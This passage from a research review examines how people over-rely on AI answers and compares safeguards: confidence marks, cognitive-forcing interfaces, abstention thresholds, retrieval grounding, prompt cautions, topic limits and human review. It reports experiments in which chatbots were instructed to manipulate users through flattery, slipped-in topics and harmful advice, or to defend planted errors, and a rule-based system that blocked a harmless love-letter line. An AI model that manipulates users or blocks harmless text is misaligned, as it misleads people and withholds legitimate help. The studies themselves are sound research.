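Highlights and expressions of doubt usually depend on the model's own confidence. If a model is overconfident, its most confident mistakes get no mark, and these may be the mistakes people most need to catch. People may also conclude that the system has checked every unmarked answer, and trust those answers more than they would if the system marked nothing.

Good calibration isn't enough to identify wrong answers, because a model's confidence can match its overall accuracy without being lower on the answers that are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites results for a method that estimates confidence from how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Its average AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, where 1 would be perfect. In the paper's example,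 a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time has to discard more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%.

The same arithmetic applies if the system marks doubtful answers instead of blocking them. To reduce the error rate among unmarked answers to 5%, it would have to mark at least 375 right answers and about 230 wrong ones out of 1,000. About 60% of all answers would then be marked, and most of those would be right, so users could reasonably start ignoring the marks. Marking only the more doubtful answers would cause fewer false alarms but leave more errors unmarked.

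Some models' confidence levels are even less useful for deciding when to show a warning. In Sánchez's test on financial documents, a warning shown only below 90% confidence would have missed every answer that GPT-5.6-sol got wrong.

The harm from unmarked errors depends on how much more people trust an answer when it has no alert. In the invented example, people follow 36 of the 40 wrong answers when there are no alerts. If alerts led people to follow every unmarked answer, instead of 90% of them, the alerts would have to catch at least 7 of the 40 wrong answers to avoid increasing over-reliance. If people followed 95% of unmarked answers, catching 4 would be enough. Fairly weak alerts can therefore still do more good than harm, but alerts that miss nearly all the errors can make people worse off.

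Some evidence suggests that people trust unmarked answers more. Cabrera and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI for items without a note, which helped in their experiment because the AI was better on those items. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, a 2025 study of warnings about fabricated content, people who saw warnings tailored to the answer were the most accurate, but they also reported more trust in the model than people who saw a standard warning or none. An interviewee in the study by Warren and colleagues took a high-confidence label to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that", though an explicit label encourages this reading more than a missing mark does.

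The 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because half of the replies in the two uncertainty groups expressed no uncertainty. If those replies looked verified, people in these groups should have done worse on the wrong ones than people whose AI never expressed doubt.

| Replies without uncertainty | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
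| Group that never saw uncertainty | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group | 92.9% | 43.6% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 32.8% |

The impersonal group was correct about as often as the group that never saw uncertainty, and the first-person group was correct more often, perhaps because doubt about some replies had spread to the others. But one participant did describe the feared reaction: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time". Kim and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. They also marked half of the replies as uncertain, and a system that marked only one reply in twenty might create more trust in the unmarked ones.

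Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether an AI that sometimes declines to answer makes its other answers look more reliable. Each of 599 people saw 18 questions put to an AI that refused none, two or four of them. The refusals did not significantly change how accurate people thought the remaining answers were, whether those answers were genuine or fabricated. However, a refusal is different from a warning mark, and participants only rated the answers and did not act on them.

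The evidence that missing marks mislead people is so far weaker than the evidence that models leave errors unmarked. An experiment could measure both problems by using a model's real errors and confidence scores. It would compare how often people follow unmarked errors when some answers are marked with how often they follow the same errors when the system has no marks.

Developers can also use signals that don't depend on the model's confidence. A confident model can still contradict itself, as in the reply about Brazil, and a second program could look for such contradictions. Source links let people check an answer against something outside the model. Developers can also test a system on questions with known answers to find the categories where it does poorly, even if it sounds sure, but they will find only the kinds of failure they test for.

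## Interfaces and training that prompt people to check

A source link helps only people who open it, and most participants in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues never did. Designers can instead require people to think before they use the AI's advice. Medical researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgment at the moment of decision. Checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" do this for doctors. An AI interface can do it by making people give their own answer first, making them wait, or hiding the advice until they ask for it.

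### Answering first, waiting or asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used cognitive forcing to address over-reliance on AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI, not a language model, made suggestions. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing one that contained little carbohydrate.

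Each person used two randomly chosen interfaces. Some interfaces showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Three others used cognitive forcing. In the "update" version, people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. The "wait" version showed a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. The "on demand" version showed the suggestion only if people clicked a button. For comparison, one interface had no AI.

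The table gives results for the first half of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The fall in over-reliance from 64% to 48% was statistically significant, and the three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another. But when the AI was wrong, people working without it still did far better than people who used it with forcing.

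Forcing also did not significantly raise the total number of right choices. Since three quarters of the suggestions were right, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% with forcing. Forcing may therefore have made people reject some good advice too. By a rough estimate from these rounded averages, it would lower the total if the AI were wrong on fewer than about one meal in five.

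People rated the forcing interfaces as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it often, but neither difference was significant. People who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A company that chooses an interface by user ratings could therefore pick one that lets more errors through.

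Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy demanding thinking. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% in that half of the sample and from 50% to 37% in the other half, where the drop was not statistically significant. But the two halves improved by similar amounts at choosing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% in the first half and from 9% to 26% in the second. They differed more on the full task, which also required the best replacement, with correct answers rising from 2% to 11% in the first half and from 3% to 6% in the second.

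Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The version by Bo and colleagues that left users to work out a language model's answer also had mixed results. Everyone in that experiment answered alone first, as in the update version, yet the control group still followed more than half of the bad advice on the law questions, so answering first still leaves a lot of over-reliance.

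### Briefings and alerts during a conversation

In those experiments, people got one piece of advice per question. In a longer conversation, a chatbot can mix manipulation with ordinary help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in this setting in August 2026. They had 150 Americans use a chatbot built on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and then research a work presentation about social media. On the researchers' instructions, the chatbot steered the user at five points in each task, and each time the user then had to make a choice. The table shows how often people across all groups went along with the steering.

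| Kind of steering | What the chatbot did | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Praised the user's taste or instincts, then made a suggestion | 77.0% |
| Claims to human experience | Described a memory or physical sensation as its own | 73.3% |
| Sneaking | Slipped in a topic the user had not raised | 68.0% |
| Harmful advice | Encouraged a risk, such as sharing clients' names | 60.0% |
| Brand bias | Described one option warmly and the other in one plain sentence | 29.3% |

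A separate AI model read each exchange and looked for these five kinds of steering. Two of the five groups, each with 30 people, saw its alerts, which came from a cartoon dog that barked beside the chat. One group could dismiss an alert, while the other had to type a reply before continuing the conversation. Two more groups read a briefing about the five kinds of steering beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The last group got no help.

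| Group | Followed the steering | Adjusted p, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | – |
| Briefing | 60.0% | .073 |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | .073 |
| Alerts | 53.7% | .004 |
| Alerts with a compulsory reply | 63.0% | .147 |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. One choice was between two real Paris hotels, and the chatbot favoured the one with the lower rating and the higher price. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts.

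Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that alerts that required a reply would work best. In their sample, these alerts did worse than plain ones, but the groups were small. A simple calculation from the published averages puts the true effect of requiring a reply between about 20 percentage points worse and 1 point better, so the experiment doesn't establish that the requirement did harm.

Timing may explain why the reply didn't help. Buçinca's interfaces held the advice back while people thought, whereas the dog barked after they had already read the chatbot's suggestion. The reply also had no minimum length. The detector was oversensitive, raising about 13 alerts in 28 exchanges, nearly a third of them when the chatbot had no instruction to steer. People who had to reply in almost half of their exchanges may have typed whatever let them carry on.

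Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the steering messages. The dismissible alerts changed people's choices but didn't lead them to flag significantly more messages, perhaps because the alerts had already pointed out the problem.

However, people can follow the chatbot's steering without over-relying on it. A sensible suggestion can come after a compliment, and accepting it still counted as following. The measure covers only choices that the chatbot tried to steer, so it can't show whether the alerts also discouraged people from accepting honest suggestions.

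### What people do when they are free to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three answers were right and three were wrong. Checking was easy but optional. A button opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

Whether people checked was largely a matter of habit. 82 people visited at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for each of the six questions, while 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to how often people checked it.

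Visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages was not associated with more right answers either. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The right answer was 2009, for France, and the wrong one was 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for internet access. Someone who checked could easily find support for the wrong year.

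People who consulted other AI tools answered more accurately, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as a way to verify. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they used such tools more than they usually did, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who consults several tools rather than from the extra check.

The experiment also gave some people a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = .03). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result, but the odds of agreeing with a right answer rose almost as much (p = .057), so warmth seems to have made people less cautious in general.

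These figures may not apply to everyone. Many people abandoned the survey when they learned that they had to install the extension.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise a science article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors and defend them. They then used a program to group similar stretches of activity, so that they could compare these patterns with how many of the errors had influenced each person's final work.

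When planning the trip, people who relied heavily on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who relied on it less did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the trip and article tasks, they also tended to spend time reading the task page at the start, which the groups with high over-reliance never did. In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it for each item and switched windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read its answer and then ranked the items on their own.

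The link between pasting and over-reliance follows partly from how Liu and colleagues scored the work. For the trip and article tasks, they measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors left in the final text, so anyone who pasted whole paragraphs was likely to score high. The 15-minute limit on each task may also have caused both the pasting and the errors.

Checking can fail even after people begin to doubt, as it did in the ranking task when people checked the chatbot's answers by asking the chatbot itself. Nine people paused for a long time, then typed and reworded questions to it. Their group's questions included "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant who relied heavily on the chatbot described explaining a disagreement to it and said "it convinced me". The chatbot had been instructed to defend its mistakes, and one without those instructions might have given way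 more often. In a separate study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people who asked ChatGPT follow-up questions changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right.

Liu and colleagues propose interfaces that respond to these signs, for example by highlighting names and numbers when someone keeps pasting from the chatbot. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Being selective could avoid much of the annoyance and loss of good advice, but neither team tested this.

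### Training

A course can teach people more than a notice can, including how language models go wrong and how to evaluate their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that trained people remain vulnerable to automation bias. Its trial, in the summer of 2025, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to assess the output critically.

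The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional references and suggestions from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. A randomly chosen half of the physicians received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI), percentage points |
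|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the harm in the three altered ones. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, physicians who received the errors got about 62% of first-choice diagnoses right on the altered cases.

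The trial doesn't show that training fails, because every physician had taken the course and only the errors were randomised. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. A test of training would have to give the course to a randomly chosen group and then show everyone the same errors.

Other evidence gives some reason to expect that teaching people about chatbots would help. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although they were no more likely to check its answers. They may have been better at judging what they found. But people who know more about chatbots can differ in many other ways, so this doesn't establish that teaching the same knowledge would help. The very short lesson that Orchinik and Rand tested in a randomised experiment did work, but against political persuasion, not factual errors.

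AI-trained physicians can also benefit from extra help while they work. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 of them six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which combined the judgments of three other language models. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

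The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The errors may also have been easier for other models to recognise than those in a hospital would be, because the researchers planted them rather than using mistakes ChatGPT had made itself. When a model makes a mistake on its own, similar models may make it too, and the light could then turn green on a wrong diagnosis.

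## Systems that withhold, ground or restrict their answers

With the traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians decided what to do about a doubtful answer. A developer can instead try to keep doubtful answers from reaching anyone, though every method of doing this also blocks some correct answers. The system can abstain when its confidence is low, answer only from retrieved documents, refuse questions outside set topics, or hold each answer until a person approves it.

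### When an answer is worth the risk

A system that can abstain produces an answer and a score for how likely that answer is to be right. It shows the user the answer if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise shows a message such as "I don't know". The score can come from a confidence rating the model generates, from the probabilities it assigns to its words, or from asking it the same question twice and comparing the replies.

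The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed putting a price on errors in the tests that developers use to compare models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

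$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if $E > 0$. Multiplying by the positive quantity $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. When both sides are expanded, the $-pt$ terms cancel, leaving $p > t$. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering when its chance of being right exceeds $t$ and abstaining otherwise.

For a threshold of $t = 0.75$, the penalty for an error is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2.) If a model has a 90% chance of being right, answering gains it $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ points on average. At 75% the average gain is exactly 0, and at 60% the model loses 0.6 points on average. The threshold can also be calculated from the penalty. If one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right answers do good, the threshold is $9/(1+9) = 0.9$.

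The rule works only if the model's estimate of $p$ is accurate. A model that estimates its chance of being correct at 80% when the true figure is 60% will answer, because the estimate implies an average gain of 0.2 points, but it will lose 0.6 points on average. A threshold also has no effect if every score is above it, as happened when Sánchez gave GPT-5.6-sol only relevant documents.

Most tests do not penalise errors. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed also give no credit for "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how this can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8%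 wrong, because it declined to answer most questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if one point is deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

In ordinary use, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be before answering, so the developer has to choose a threshold for them. No single threshold suits every question.

### Errors stopped and right answers lost

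In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues also measured the benefits and drawbacks of a simple abstention filter, using SimpleQA and four leading models of early 2026. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first one, and if not, the system replies "I don't know". The error rates in the table are calculated from the published scores, so each could be off by a percentage point.

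| Model | Right answers without and with the filter | Wrong answers without and with the filter | Share of errors stopped | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 33% | 8% |

The filter blocked two to five correct answers for every ten errors it stopped. That is a good trade unless giving a correct answer is much more valuable than preventing an error. But the filter lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason not to use it.

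Even with the filter, about a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong, as were more than a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. A model that makes the same mistake twice passes the consistency check, and the user cannot tell from the reply.

Telling the models the penalty for an error also helped. When the question stated that a wrong answer would lose as many points as a right answer earned, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the filter and to 0.30 with it. But the models remained overconfident. At a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four unfiltered models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

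These rates come from obscure questions, such as which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president. On easier questions, there are fewer errors for a filter to block and more correct answers that it could wrongly withhold.

### Answers that must come from a source

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has the model answer from supplied documents instead of relying on what it learned in training. The system searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. A stricter version tells the model to use only those passages. It may also check each claim against the passages and remove any that they don't support. If the search finds nothing relevant, the system should tell the user.

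A system that searches for sources before answering can still make mistakes. The search may return the wrong passage or an outdated one, or the model may misread a good one. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the model may answer from memory. Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Search also doesn't help with mistakes in reasoning, such as miscounting the letters in a word the user supplied.

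The drug-research project *Bridging the computational-experimental gap* (2026) is a small example of strict grounding. The researchers had a language model classify scientific abstracts by whether they supported a possible Alzheimer's treatment, using only the text of the abstract. They checked 50 classifications by hand and found no invented evidence. Human experts agreed with 41 of the 50. In the other nine, the model labeled weak or indirect evidence "neutral" where the experts saw it as positive.

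So the constraint excluded some useful positives here and let through no false ones. But if the true rate of fabrication were as high as 6%, about one in twenty samples of 50 would contain no fabrications. A model also has much less room to invent things when it sorts abstracts into a few categories than when it answers a question in its own words.

Reading a document well is a different skill from recognising that it doesn't contain the answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions whose answers the models should not know. Some asked about invented people or things, some about events after the model's training, and some about very obscure facts. The rest asked for a value that the researchers had left out of a document they supplied. Each model's score, from 0 to 1, combines how often it abstained or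 hedged, how often it avoided stating something false without hedging, and how well its confidence matched its accuracy when it answered.

Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, even though the models were nearly perfect at extracting information that a document did contain. A company that tests its retrieval system only on questions its documents can answer could miss a serious weakness. The researchers turned off both web search and extended reasoning, so the same models may do better in products that use these features.

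The quality of the search also affects confidence. Fable 5 became overconfident when Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the relevant ones, and real collections contain many irrelevant documents.

### A caution for the model

A developer can also address a warning to the model instead of the user. Omar, Sorin, Collins and eight co-authors tested this in 2025 in a study led from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. They wrote 300 short medical cases, each containing one invented detail, and gave them to six language models. The invented details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a physical finding called the "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay (2025). The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail. One chatbot described the fictitious Casper-Lew syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, a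 stiff neck and headaches.

The researchers then added a caution to the prompt, instructing the model to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating.

| | Elaborated on the false detail, no caution | With the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |

Both drops were statistically significant. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's word choices less random, brought no significant improvement.

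This effect is much larger than most of the trials found for warnings aimed at people, though the outcomes differ too much for a direct comparison. One advantage of cautioning the model is that it processes its instructions with every question, while a user may never look at the line under the chat box. The caution also specified an action, whereas "ChatGPT can make mistakes" leaves readers to work out what to do.

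The gain still falls well short of safety, since the average model went along with the false detail in more than 40% of cases. Newer models aren't necessarily better. The software vendor Respan reports that in a 2026 follow-up, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the caution (65% against 53%). Because every case contained a false detail, the test can't measure the caution's drawbacks. For example, the caution might also lead a model to refuse to discuss a real but rare disease because the term is unfamiliar. To measure that, researchers would need to include cases in which every detail is true.

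In the Mount Sinai press release *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Girish Nadkarni, a co-author of the study, calls for tools that can "spot dubious input, respond with caution" and keep human oversight central, but says "we're not there yet".

### Topic limits and human review

A developer can narrow a system's range by listing the subjects it may address. A sorting program, which can be another language model, then compares each question with the list. Questions on listed subjects go to the main model, and the rest get a fixed reply, perhaps with the name of someone who can help. The sorting program may reject a permitted question because of unusual wording, or let through a forbidden one that resembles something on the list.

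Limiting a system to a narrow range of topics makes it easier to test, but the limit blocks right and wrong answers alike on all other topics. It is therefore a crude way to prevent errors unless the model is often wrong about the excluded topics or an error on them would be very harmful. Few researchers have measured how many errors topic limits prevent or how many useful answers they block.

In review before release, a person checks the system's draft against a source, then approves, corrects or rejects it. Blanchard and colleagues describe this as a form of independent verification but give no figures for how many errors reviewers catch.

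Reviewers probably don't catch every error, since even AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. A reviewer has some advantages over an ordinary user, including expertise, time set aside for checking, and responsibility for the result. But those advantages shrink as the number of answers to review grows. At three minutes each, 1,000 answers take 50 hours.

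A company could save time by sending reviewers only the answers for which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Wrong answers above the threshold would then reach users without review.

### Claims that only a new architecture can work

Some researchers argue that prompts, training and better scoring can't solve the problem because it comes from the design of language models. Almost all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that a transformer represents patterns in text, not facts about the world. They say it can't detect when it lacks the facts, and because it must always continue the text, it produces something plausible instead.

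The paper proposing the "Licensing Oracle" concludes that only an outside check can eliminate hallucinations. The oracle compares each factual claim with an ontology, a structured database of things and the relations between them, and forces the system to abstain if the claim doesn't fit. The paper reports that the oracle prevented all false answers and achieved "perfect abstention precision", which normally means that every abstention was warranted.

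OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The SimpleQA results support this. GPT-5-mini, a transformer with no oracle attached, declined to answer 63.2% of the questions. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers would earn credit, it answered almost all of them, but its share of right answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. About nine in ten of the extra answers were therefore wrong. The model had mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly, which would be hard to explain if it had no usable signal of its own ignorance.

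Users benefit when such signals spare them a false answer, even if the signals are a learned pattern of text and not knowledge, as Ackermann and Emanuilov would argue. Their claim that such signals won't remove every error is better supported, since GPT-5-mini still got a fifth of the questions wrong.

The oracle's perfect result is also less impressive than it sounds, because the tests used controlled datasets and depended on a database against which the oracle could check the facts. With a complete and accurate database, a system can in principle reject every false claim, much as a spelling checker can reject every string that isn't in its dictionary. But no such database covers everything people ask a general chatbot. If a true claim is missing from the database, the oracle has to block it or let it through unchecked. The approach therefore suits narrow products much better than open conversation.

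Zou (2025), in *Box Maze*, proposes three controls that would sit between the model and the user. One keeps a fixed, time-stamped record of the conversation, one checks the reasoning for contradictions, and one stops the output if an instruction conflicts with basic rules such as honesty. Zou reports these controls cut failures from about 40% to below 1%.

That comparison used 20 scenarios, so a single failure would be 5%, and "below 1%" can only mean that there were none. A system with a true failure rate of 14% would pass all 20 about one time in twenty. Zou also removed one control at a time, tested each version on ten scenarios, and reports failure rates of 45%, 28% and 35%, but ten pass-or-fail results can only give multiples of 10%.

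The tests were also unrealistic. Zou asked existing models to role-play the system's rules instead of building it, so the experiment tested prompt instructions more than an architecture. The scenarios put extreme pressure on the model, for example by telling it that the user would die unless it confessed to a conversation that never took place. Models show ordinary overconfidence, such as giving a wrong date in reply to a simple question, without any pressure.

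In another test, a user asked for help with a last love letter and wanted to add "I will always be watching you". The system stopped, treating the line as an intrusion, although a dying person would probably mean it as comfort. It did not stop when the user wrote of being reincarnated as a cat and watching the recipient's children, which Zou had designed as the harder violation. Zou describes this failure as the expected limit of the first version. The two results suggest that fixed rules can block harmless text and miss the same idea in different words.

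*OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) is a better-controlled test of a new design, in medical imaging. It compared two versions of a model, built on the same base model and trained on the same images. One version wrote its answer as text, while the other chose from a list of possible answers and gave each a probability. In three of four groups of tasks, the two were similarly accurate, but the gap between stated probability and actual accuracy was 9 to 126 times smaller for the version that chose from a list. In the fourth, counting blood cells, the text version did better.

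A threshold needs good probabilities, so this is evidence that design can help. But each group had only 126 to 200 test items, and the new version also received more detailed training signals, which may explain part of the gain. Tang and Chen caution that their results don't show the model is ready for clinics. The method also needs a list of possible answers, which users don't supply when they ask a chatbot to explain a tax rule, for example.

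Architecture still matters, because the consistency filter, retrieval and the oracle all add something outside the model. But a one-line caution and a stated penalty for errors also reduced errors in the same kind of model, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that only architecture works.

### When the answer is missing

A filter's benefit also depends on what people do when it withholds an answer. Developers often estimate that benefit by assuming people will then decide as well as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

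Each clinician read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none of them. Each disease has its own treatment. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, an AI model gave a separate prediction for each disease. A random group of 125 clinicians saw every prediction. For the other 134, the system replaced wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you".

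The table covers only the predictions that the filter picked out for withholding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the missed ones, which stayed significantly above the level without AI. It restored less than half of the overall accuracy lost to the wrong predictions, although the remaining gap of seven percentage points was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this condition a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

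The filter in this experiment was better than almost any real one. The researchers built it from the known diagnoses, so it withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it withheld were correct. The extra missed treatments therefore came from how clinicians responded, not from poor filtering.

Clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as a hint that the disease was absent, even though they all had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. Or the diseases that still had a prediction may have come to mind more easily. Experience with AI decision tools might help. Among clinicians who had never used one at work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people.

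The cases without AI always came first in the study, so tiredness could account for some of the later mistakes. It was also an online survey, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. An earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, which Jabbour and colleagues cite, found that withholding could reduce the harm of wrong AI predictions, but people in that experiment saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. A partial answer may be harder to interpret than a complete refusal.

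A system that rarely needs to withhold anything may still not help the people who use it. Bean and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,298 people, using ten medical scenarios. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, members of the public who had help from leading models identified the relevant conditions and chose the right kind of care less often than the models did alone. These participants did no better than people who used their usual sources.

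This result limits what any filter on the output can achieve. If a user leaves out an important symptom, the model's answer can be sound for the question it received but wrong for the patient. A confidence threshold is unlikely to block that answer. A system that asked about missing symptoms before answering might help more, but that is a different constraint and would need its own trial.

### A disclaimer and a filter on 1,000 answers

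In the law-question experiment by Bo and colleagues, people followed 56% of bad advice without a disclaimer and 44% with one. At those rates, if a hypothetical chatbot gave 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people would accept 56 of the wrong answers without a disclaimer and 44 with one. A filter that blocked half of the wrong answers would reduce the number accepted to 28 without a disclaimer. If it also blocked 5% of the right answers, 45 of those would be lost.

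People therefore accept 16 fewer errors with the filter than with the disclaimer, but the filter also withholds 45 correct answers. People followed about 66% of good advice in the experiment, so they would have used about 30 of the 45. The filter is the better choice if accepting one error does more harm than losing $30/16 \approx 1.9$ useful answers.

The table's last column gives this break-even figure for filters of different quality. One row uses the rates that Kalai and colleagues measured for GPT-5's consistency check. The topic limit refuses 200 questions on subjects where the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, so it blocks 40 wrong answers and 160 right ones.

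| Safeguard | Wrong answers shown | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers blocked | Useful answers one error must outweigh to beat the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 56 | 0 | – |
| Disclaimer | 100 | 44 | 0 | – |
| Filter: stops 50% of errors, blocks 5% of right answers | 50 | 28 | 45 | 1.9 |
| The same filter with a disclaimer | 50 | 22 | 45 | 1.4 |
| Weak filter: stops 20%, blocks 5% | 80 | 45 | 45 | Never better |
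| Strong filter: stops 80%, blocks 2% | 20 | 11 | 18 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 consistency check: stops 68%, blocks 14% | 32 | 18 | 126 | 3.2 |
| Topic limit | 60 | 34 | 160 | 10 |

A filter has to stop at least 22% of errors to beat the disclaimer when only accepted errors are counted. The strong filter is better than the disclaimer for almost any purpose. The consistency check makes sense only where errors are fairly harmful, and the topic limit only where they are very harmful.

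On SimpleQA, the same consistency check blocked only about two of GPT-5's right answers for every ten errors it stopped. Here it blocks almost twice as many right answers as errors. The results differ because GPT-5 was wrong nearly half the time on SimpleQA, while this chatbot is wrong one time in ten. As models become more accurate, a filter has to become more selective to remain worth using.

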